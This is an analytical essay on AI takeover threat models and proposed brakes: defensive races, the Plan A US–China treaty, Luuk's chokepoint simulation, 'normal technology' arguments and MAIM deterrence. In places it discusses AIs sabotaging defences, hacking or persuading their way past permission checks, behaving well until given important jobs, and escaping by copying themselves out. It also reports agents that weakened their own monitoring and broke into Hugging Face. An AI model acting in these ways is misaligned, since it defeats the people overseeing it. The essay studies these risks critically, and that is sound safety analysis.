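In his point-by-point reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees with parts of the essay. He shares the worry about building a single dominant AI and suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one in his story. On sheep and wolves, he points out that we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, but thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned whatever else people do.

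His main objection is that the defenders would be too far behind. He fears that a six-month lead would be too big to overcome during an intelligence explosion. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months, so the careful company would probably fall behind. The leading companies are close enough together in late 2026, but small leads may widen if AI takes over most of the research.

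Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario. He predicted that it would have a timing problem, because nobody could build the loyal advisers until 2028, when Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. Both objections depend on a fast takeoff. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a takeover and the physical construction it needs would take several years anyway, so defenders six months behind should be fine. That seems right for factories and air filters, but six months could matter a lot in a cyberattack.

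The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a harder problem in the same discussion. AIs would develop the defences, and in *AI 2027* all the best AIs are on the same side. They could fail to invent a defence that would stop their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. The objection applies even without a fast takeoff. Slow progress would give people more time to spot bad defences, but they might still have no one trustworthy to build better ones.

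Davidson suggested a way to catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten good ways to stop OpenAI's leaders from gaining too much power. He thought the company probably isn't pursuing any of them, yet there is no public outcry. People can't tell whether it is being sinister or just has different priorities. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that a company's whole staff would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that it would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it. Davidson's test could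 therefore be useful, but mainly to people who were already suspicious enough to run it.

If all the AIs are misaligned, people might still hope to set them against each other. One commenter suggested that an AI facing two rivals might prefer to side with humans in return for, say, 80% of the universe's resources, since a deal among the AIs would leave it with about a third. Another replied that humans couldn't enforce the bargain, and that any tool the AI gave them to verify it would be a trick. Brin's hope that rival AIs would compete for our support faces much the same difficulty.

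Demski also doubted that Buterin achieves much by rebutting particular attacks, because a superintelligence would probably think of better ones than people can. A defender has to stop every attack, since an attacker may need only one to succeed. Small risks add up, as in Armstrong's chain of AIs. If ten independent defences each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only about 35%.

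But the advantage shifts to the defender if the attacker has to win everywhere. Suppose fifty regions run their own defences and the AI has a 90% chance of overcoming each one. If those chances are independent, its chance of overcoming all fifty is only about 0.5%. This supports Buterin's emphasis on local control, since an AI must defeat every region to kill everyone. However, regions that bought the same software could all fall together. An AI could also take over without killing everyone, and a few well-defended regions might be unable to win back the rest of the world. People must defend many fronts whatever the speed of takeoff, though a slow one gives them longer to discover which fronts they have neglected.

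Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people build defences before a disaster. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He also noted that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. His objection doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because more time helps only if people use it. The head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos is a modest counterexample. But one company could arrange that by itself, whereas cleaning the air in the world's buildings would take many governments and landlords.

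### Plan A: slowing AI down by agreement

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo's group turned from forecasting to advice. The scenario describes what the group calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of its authors, Thomas Larsen, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Alexander, who wrote a smaller part of it than of *AI 2027*, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten:

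1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The plan's authors think they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.
3. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Existing companies still build and sell AI beneath the ceiling.
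4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts and use them to work on alignment. The AIs stay in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
5. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make ordinary policy.

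Plan A's ceiling improves on the committee in *AI 2027* because it stays in place when people can't agree. Both countries must agree to raise it, whereas OpenBrain's committee needed a majority to slow down an AI that was already running. Demski's objection still applies, though, since AIs that watch one another may have the same flaws. Plan A is slower by comparison, but Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy might still double every year, which would leave governments with rapid change to keep up with.

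Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. Treaties tend to collapse, and the New START agreement on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. China or the United States might secretly use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI. The authors estimate this would take somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms might also make it possible to train such an AI on a university's computers, in which case inspecting large data centres would not be enough. Unequal growth is another danger. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, so the plan confines AI-driven growth to zones that both sides monitor.

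Plan A openly assumes that America "makes only good choices", while other countries behave as they normally would. One Astral Codex Ten reader called this so fantastic that smaller problems hardly matter, and another asked which president could make such a deal. The assumption is reasonable in a description of what governments should do, but the scenario therefore isn't evidence of how likely they are to do it. In *AI 2027*, the same group had a president refuse a pause because his country was ahead.

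*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, doubts that China would sign. It puts America's lead in AI at about eight months, but says that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that it is about to lose. Its larger objection is that the plan explains how each country would monitor the other but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until China gives way. The plan's side replied that the countries would still be better off than they are now, and invited anyone with a better procedure to propose it. That is fair, but it still leaves the hardest decisions to the good judgement that the plan assumes.

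The essay also warns that if governments can inspect nearly all AI computing and people use AI for nearly everything, governments could read almost anything. Plan A also bans new advanced open-weight models, which conflicts with Buterin's wish to spread AI widely enough for people to defend themselves. The reply concedes that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use.

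Each country could also disable the other's AI computers if it thought the other was cheating or had lost control. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air. For a runaway AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether anything has happened. OpenBrain's committee had similarly disputed evidence and split 6–4.

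## Required permissions and slow experiments as brakes

OpenBrain's committee and the two governments in Plan A have to decide whether an AI has become dangerous, perhaps on disputed evidence. A chokepoint, a step that needs someone else's permission, slows an AI down even when nobody suspects it. Experiments also slow it down, because greater intelligence doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster. If these delays are long enough, ordinary institutions might have time to restrain even a very capable AI.

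In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer uses a simulation to study delays from both required permissions and slow experiments. Drug development shows why ideas alone aren't enough. Chemists have about 10^33 potentially interesting molecules to choose from. Making a promising one takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

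### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk explains an AI's effect on the world with three scores, each between 0 and 1. Intelligence (*I*) is how well the AI picks ideas that turn out to be right, compared with another system that has the same information and computing budget. Knowledge (*K*) is what it can look up without running experiments or gaining new access. Control (*C*) is the range of actions it can take with its current permissions, tools and physical access. Its impact is then

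IKC + KC + C

The first term stands for new discoveries, which require all three. Luuk argues that Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity without modern algebra, calculus and the experiments that prompted Einstein's theory. The second term stands for following known recipes, which takes little intelligence. The third stands for power alone, as when a mediocre ruler inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it.

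We can rewrite the formula as C × (1 + K + IK), so control multiplies everything else. Halving control always halves the impact, but removing intelligence reduces the impact by a third at most. The conclusion in the paper's title is therefore built into the formula. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and doesn't claim to have measured anything with it. The formula also describes a single moment, whereas in most takeover stories an AI uses its intelligence to get more control.

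To deal with change over time, Luuk lists six conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or still has to get it.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it can get it quickly.
4. It can quickly turn the knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe.
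5. Knowledge and control together make it able to carry one out.
6. It soon uses that ability to do harm.

Slow experiments prevent condition 3 from being met, and chokepoints prevent condition 4. But slow experiments don't protect anyone if the AI already knows enough, for example because a dangerous system already exists behind a weak permission check. They also help little if the AI can do everything it needs on computers. And since the six conditions are sufficient but not necessary, slower or accidental catastrophes could still happen even if one condition isn't met.

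### How much does better judgement help?

Suppose an agent has a pool of untested ideas, and a fraction *r* of them would work. Luuk represents its intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best idea available, which is sure to work. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

π = β + (1 − β)r

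On average, the agent needs 1/π tests to find an idea that works. To see how much faster a more intelligent agent is, we divide its π by the other agent's:

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. The superintelligent agent has no advantage if every idea works, but it is about 4.8 times as fast as the ordinary one (0.91/0.19) if one idea in ten works, and 8.3 times as fast if one in a hundred does. As *r*, the share of ideas that work, approaches zero, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. It never exceeds 9 because lucky guesses help the weaker agent more.

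The maximum of 9 depends entirely on the two scores. If ordinary researchers rated 0.01 instead of 0.1, the maximum would be 90. Luuk also tried agents that guessed almost all the time, and the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as the worst of them. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist, so we can't use the formula to work out how much faster than people a superintelligence would be. The top of the scale is also perfect choice from a given list, so an agent gets no credit for thinking of something that isn't on it.

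### What the simulation found

The simulated agents test one idea at a time and keep those that improve their overall score. Many ideas don't help, and others can be tested only after the agent has confirmed earlier ones. Luuk ran agents at five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each, and recorded how long each agent took to make the last improvement available to it.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect agent (β = 1) | Advantage of superintelligent over ordinary |
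|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas are duds. Adding duds to the first scenario raises the advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent slows down. The superintelligent agent takes about as long as before, so a large advantage isn't evidence of rapid progress. Luuk is right about this, but a fast takeoff doesn't require a large advantage. A regulator needs to know how soon the AI will finish, and the table's small numbers for digital work are the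 worrying ones.

The perfect agent needs 902 units of time for physical work and 9.4 for digital work. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, since the perfect agent succeeds about nine times in either case. The simulation therefore shows how slow experiments would affect a very good researcher, but not how slow real experiments would be. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the ordinary one in a little over seven years.

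In the chokepoint scenarios, Luuk places ten mandatory delays at the steps that the most later steps depend on. At these steps, a digital test takes 20 times as long as usual and a physical test five times as long. In the digital case, the superintelligent agent's advantage falls from 8.6 to 2.8. The time it needs rises almost fivefold, while the ordinary agent's rises by a factor of 1.6, so Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow a more intelligent agent disproportionately.

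In absolute terms, however, chokepoints delay the superintelligent agent less than the ordinary agent, by 41 units of time against 56. Its proportional delay is larger because it wasted so little time to begin with. If a digital test takes an hour, chokepoints stretch the superintelligent agent's work from about ten hours to just over two days, which is still too short for a regulator who needs six months to react. In the physical case, where each test takes a month, chokepoints add nearly nine months, which would be enough.

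Real chokepoints could also restrain an AI more than the simulated ones do, because a person who controls one can refuse permission. In the simulation, permission always arrives after the delay. Even a two-day delay might be long enough for an alert engineer to stop something, though not for a court to do so.

### Can an AI shorten the experiments?

Each simulated agent keeps the same β throughout, so none gets better at research. Luuk argues the simulation still captures self-improvement on a small scale, because confirming one idea can open up many others. That seems unconvincing, since the agent gets no better at choosing and no quicker at testing. But letting β rise wouldn't change the minimum time, because even the perfect agent needs 902 units for physical work. To finish sooner, an AI would have to make the experiments faster, run several at once or do without some of them.

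Luuk calls fixed test times the model's "strongest structural commitment". But an AI might design better instruments, or a single experiment that settles several questions. Luuk replies that somebody would first have to build and check any new method, but accepts that later tests could then become much faster, a possibility the simulation leaves out. For example, nine tests that take 100 units of time each take 900 in total, but if the first produced an instrument that made the other eight ten times as fast, all nine would take 180.

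Running experiments in parallel could help as much. Nine unrelated tests in nine laboratories would take 100 units instead of 900. Luuk answers that later experiments often depend on earlier results, and that a second laboratory doesn't make the first one's cells grow faster. Running many laboratories also requires money and permission, which gives people more opportunities to intervene. These are good answers, but they make the delay depend on the longest chain of experiments that must run in sequence. The simulated agents needed only about 9 to 12 successes. If Hanson is right that new technologies take thousands of small discoveries, and even a hundred of those had to come in sequence at a month each, the work would take more than eight years.

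Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence and so skip many experiments. Luuk answers with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. The example shows how long it can take to confirm a prediction. But an AI planning an attack may not need certainty. It could use a weapon that would probably work, especially if it could try several.

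AI research is the obvious place for tests to get shorter, because researchers do most of it on computers. Luuk accepts that fast trial and error is possible there, and the superintelligent agent finishes soonest in the simulation's digital scenario without chokepoints. Training a large model still takes time, electricity and scarce chips, and in *AI 2027* a shortage of computing power for experiments slows OpenBrain's AIs. So AI research probably falls somewhere between the digital and physical scenarios. But a company's AI could become far more capable inside its data centres before it had to wait for laboratory cultures or manufacturing, and Luuk's brakes would slow what it did after that.

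### Would the chokepoints hold?

The simulation assumes that no amount of intelligence can get an agent past a chokepoint. A real AI might break into the system that grants permission, or talk someone into granting it. To guard against this, Luuk proposes separating duties, so that fooling one person isn't enough, and requiring a further approval through another channel, such as a physical key. Luuk calls this putting "physics in the loop".

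Luuk concedes that such controls are ultimately futile, and only alignment is left, if every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most critical functions and a superintelligence will always find it. But the AI would have to find the flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on the particular system, so it seems better to examine each system than to ask whether superintelligence beats security in general. One badly protected system could still be enough, and OpenAI's agents have already weakened monitoring that was meant to restrain them.

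Luuk would rather limit control and knowledge than intelligence, but the simulation gives little support for this preference. In the physical scenario, chokepoints raise the superintelligent agent's time from 979 units to 1,846, while replacing it with an ordinary agent raises the time to 8,753. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Luuk chose how long the chokepoint delays would last. Luuk also argues on practical grounds that companies won't want to build a less intelligent AI because it is less useful, and that someone else could still build a smarter one. Luuk adds that restricting intelligence does nothing about people or programs that can cause harm with known recipes.

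Luuk also argues that nobody could reduce a running AI's intelligence faster than it improved itself, and that if takeoff were slow enough for this to work, limits on control and knowledge would work too. But nobody could install chokepoints during a fast takeoff either. Both kinds of limit have to be in place beforehand, and a company can limit intelligence in advance by deciding not to train a model above some level of ability.

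### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already made a broader case for limiting what AI can do in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They later added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

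Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its surroundings. People could lose control if AI became more capable, its capability gave it power, and it then used that power against them. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, but think institutions can keep them from turning into power.

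People adopt new technology slowly. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout, working practices and staff training. Learning can also be slow. A program called AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from millions of crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI with important jobs only after it has worked well in minor ones.

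This applies less to power that an AI takes than to power that people give it. Discussing misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to either, if it could break into their computers. It could also behave well in minor jobs until it had a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. But the detectors may lag behind, as they do with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

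Their advice on control partly conflicts with Luuk's. They warn that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, that person will become a rubber stamp or the company will lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Luuk also wants monitoring, along with narrow permissions, and the two positions are compatible if approval is required only for a few of the most dangerous steps, so that the approver has time to think about each request.

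Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be hard for an AI to talk an official into knowingly approving something terrible. But a harmful request could look like routine maintenance, and approving it would then seem to be in everyone's interest.

### Many defences or one?

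Narayanan and Kapoor want society to be resilient, able to absorb a shock and keep working. They would improve cybersecurity, screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect whistleblowers and build early-warning systems. The main alternative is nonproliferation, in which governments restrict who may have powerful AI. They consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and a leaked model or a cheaper way to train one would defeat it. It also leaves many products depending on the same few models, so the products share the same weaknesses. They compare these shared weaknesses to those that let worms spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

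The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay also favors having several regulators over one in charge of everything, which is close to Madison's approach. But it concedes that some of the measures it supports, including competition, open models and multiple regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. It advises pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. This is sensible if there is time to change course. In a fast takeoff there might not be, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

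Checks and balances may be one reason governments haven't built these defences, since a government with more checks on its power may be slower to build them. In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor write that decades of accumulated veto points and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to act. Resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour repairing the ordinary process.

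After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are significant because an argument based on slow adoption doesn't cover an AI that causes trouble before its release.

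They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so in that case a company failed to use its brakes. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the agents misbehaved openly and covered their tracks badly while they were still far from able to cause serious harm, and that the public reacted fiercely. One would hope to see this if AI develops gradually. However, outsiders mostly learn about the agents that get caught, so other agents may have hidden their misbehaviour well.

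### Taking automated research seriously

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about AI that does AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the prospect seriously and plan to test it repeatedly at a new research organisation, STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

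Most tests of automated research use tasks with answers that are easy to check. The three researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. This counts against the idea that AI can already replace a whole research team. AI could still greatly speed up a company's work if people chose the questions and AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, because many of those results are easy to check.

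Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some bottlenecks. For cases where AI finds promising drugs much faster than hospitals can test them, they ask whether regulators could make trials more efficient, or whether simulations could replace some trials. Patients would benefit, but slow trials are among the delays Luuk counts on, and an AI could use better simulations for purposes other than medicine. Institutions would have to speed up useful experiments without making dangerous ones easier, even though the same laboratory often runs both kinds.

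### Replies from people who expect a fast takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* acknowledges a basic disagreement between its forecasters and the normal-technology writers. Its forecasters expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any calculation of what it "can't possibly do" will be irrelevant. This is a fair warning about limits derived from today's systems, but it doesn't answer Luuk's point, because an AI that is much better at choosing experiments may still have to wait for the results. The forecasters would also need to show that the AI could make the necessary experiments quick or unnecessary.

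Another essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, challenges the use of history as a guide to AI. It grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because electricity spread slowly while people redesigned factories, and electric motors couldn't help them do it. If AI can rewrite a company's software and retrain its staff, the past pace of adoption is a poor guide, at least where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled work. It is a better guide where the obstacle is a law, a habit or the time a patient takes to recover.

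According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, Thompson agrees that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, but worries that new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. A chokepoint guards a step that somebody has already recognised as dangerous, so an AI that finds another route may not need anyone's permission. General defences such as secure software would help with some of these routes, which is a good argument for having resilience as well as permissions.

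The most serious difficulty is that people may release the brakes themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee does so, partly because it fears China. Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure leads companies to remove approvals that slow them down. A government in an arms race has even more reason to do so. A rule requiring a waiting period might stay in force longer than one that lets an official approve requests at once, since nobody would have to take the blame for refusing. But a government that thought its rival was about to build a superintelligence could shorten the wait or abolish it.

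## Deterrence between states that fear a rival's superintelligence

A government that feared a rival's AI could also try to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do this and want to base a system of deterrence on that expectation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang leads Meta's AI work.

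"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival a decisive strategic advantage. Since every power can foresee this, none should make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Deterrence is a balance of power in which states check each other by force. It meets one of Madison's conditions very well, because Chinese officials don't owe their jobs or pay to American ones and have strong reasons to resist them. But Madison's branches could block one another by lawful means, such as a veto, whereas states have no court above them that can decide whether an attack was justified.

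Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks by severity the ways a state could sabotage a rival's work on artificial superintelligence (ASI). They run from cyberattacks on data centres, through cut cables and missile strikes, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would ruin electronics across the continent. The sabotage would start with the mildest option, which gives the other side a chance to back down.

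### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence hold. They think AI lacks four of them and may lack the rest.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden step | Launching a missile | Progress is gradual, with no obvious line to cross |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming | Outsiders may not see a project or grasp what its AI can do |
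| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can imitate other countries |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows what an advanced AI could disable |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Sabotage may fail, or cause only a delay |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads don't launch themselves | An AI might act against its owners |
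| Shared understanding | Both sides know what an attack would bring | States have no settled expectations |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM is a system of pre-emption, though critics judge it as one of retaliation. The paper compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state that disables a project before it succeeds doesn't need to survive a first strike, and nobody has to know who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

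The reply deals with those two features, but pre-emption has a serious drawback. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is real because it can still hit back afterwards, whereas one that waits to confirm a rival's superintelligence may lose the ability to respond. Under MAIM, governments would therefore have to act on forecasts while frightened.

### Four needs and three speeds

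For MAIM to work, states must detect a dangerous project, agree on what counts as a forbidden step, be able to disable the project, and avoid starting a larger war. The length of takeoff affects all four.

| Need | Takeoff of days | Takeoff of months | Takeoff of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the project | Spies would need live access already | Possible, but analysts may misread what they see | Likely, though states have time to hide or disperse computers |
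| Agreeing on a forbidden step | States must have set it well before takeoff | Fully automated AI research could serve | Each advance may look too small to fight over |
| Disabling the project | Only an attack prepared in advance could work | Sabotage might wipe out the leader's advantage | The leader can rebuild, so attackers must keep trying |
| Limiting escalation | No time for warnings | Time for a few rounds of pressure and talks | Time for treaties and inspections, but also for more crises |

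Deterrence breaks down almost completely if takeoff lasts days. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spying and sabotage couldn't keep up. A government might set its cyberweapons to fire automatically, but a false alarm could then start a war before anyone checked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. If that window is too short, they say, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

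Even a takeoff lasting months may leave too little time for gradual pressure. Suppose each act of sabotage, with the other government's reply, takes three weeks. Four rounds would take twelve weeks, which fits into a six-month takeoff but not a two-month one. A takeoff lasting years allows many rounds, but Delaney points out that the leader may then never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. MAIM therefore seems to suit a takeoff that is slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to make them fear the leader will dominate them.

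### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose making an "intelligence recursion" the forbidden step, meaning AI research done entirely by AIs. But companies hand research over to AIs gradually, so a state could give them a little more each month without ever doing anything that seemed worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Sarma and colleagues' threshold, AIs doing half of AI research, is more definite, but a foreign government would still have to measure that share from outside.

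Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example supports their point, but it also counts against MAIM, because if the threat stops China from attacking the grid, it could also stop China from attacking an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney make this argument, citing the 2018 American nuclear policy review, and suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk domination than to risk nuclear war.

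### Seeing the project and stopping it

Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could just as easily miss real progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold adds that the spying MAIM needs is hard to tell apart from stealing secrets to win the race.

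Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand them. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argues that a state can't credibly threaten to punish a step it can't see, so it needs inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to produce them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary espionage and move on to inspections later. That could work if early spying reveals enough to make the threat credible. This is more plausible for China, since American AI companies have weak security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate.

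A state could try to disable a rival's AI project by attacking its data centres. The most advanced AI currently depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that moving them underground would be difficult. But Abecassis notes that engineers can restart a damaged training run from its last good version. He also estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never halted it. He doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world.

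A delay might be enough to protect the attacker, though. A country six months ahead loses its lead if sabotage delays it by six months while its rival keeps working. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a leader's model also counts as a maiming attack, because it closes the gap without destroying anything. But the leader will presumably retaliate in kind, and if both lose six months, the gap is six months again, so each side would have to keep attacking for as long as the race lasted.

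### The temptation to strike early

A short calculation shows why uncertainty is dangerous. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is about to gain dominance at *p*, the loss from being dominated at *L*, and the cost of an attack, including the risk of war, at *C*. If the attack is sure to work, it pays whenever

p × L > C

If domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as an attack to prevent it, the government should strike whenever it thinks the probability of domination is above 10%. At 10%, nine attacks in ten would hit a project that wasn't about to let the rival dominate anyone. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side may want to attack first. Arnold describes this spiral, in which each government expects to be attacked if the other thinks it is close to superintelligence.

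Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but blame them on the race, which would frighten states even if no one had heard of MAIM. They argue that agreed limits, regular talks and gradual pressure would make panic less likely. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but the plan also calls on states to prepare sabotage and avoid protecting their own projects too heavily, which makes an attack easier to order. Delaney writes that, for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, this might mean putting data centres in remote places, so that attacks kill fewer people, and keeping cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals can see in. Thieves could exploit the weaker security, and so could an AI trying to copy itself out.

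Delaney has also roughly estimated the odds at each step, assuming that America leads and China responds. Delaney puts the chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely at 70%. If it does, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that America backs down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that the attacks do serious damage and America doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a scheme meant to keep the peace should have a better ratio of success to failure after an attack.

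A crisis over something other than AI could increase the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Once fighting had begun there, attacks on data centres would seem less extreme. Countries with little AI of their own also pose a risk. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

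### When the rival has lost control

Threats work on leaders who can still call off a project. If an AI has escaped its makers' control, their government may fear an attack but be unable to stop the AI. Deterrence against a runaway AI therefore has to work beforehand, by making governments less willing to risk creating one.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may work fairly well as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated research is a likely way both to win the race and to lose control of AI, so even a country's allies would have reason to oppose it. Forbidding it would reduce both dangers. But the threat has to influence whoever runs the project, and in America private companies make many of the important decisions. If the government can't restrain those companies, it can't comply with a rival's demand that they stop.

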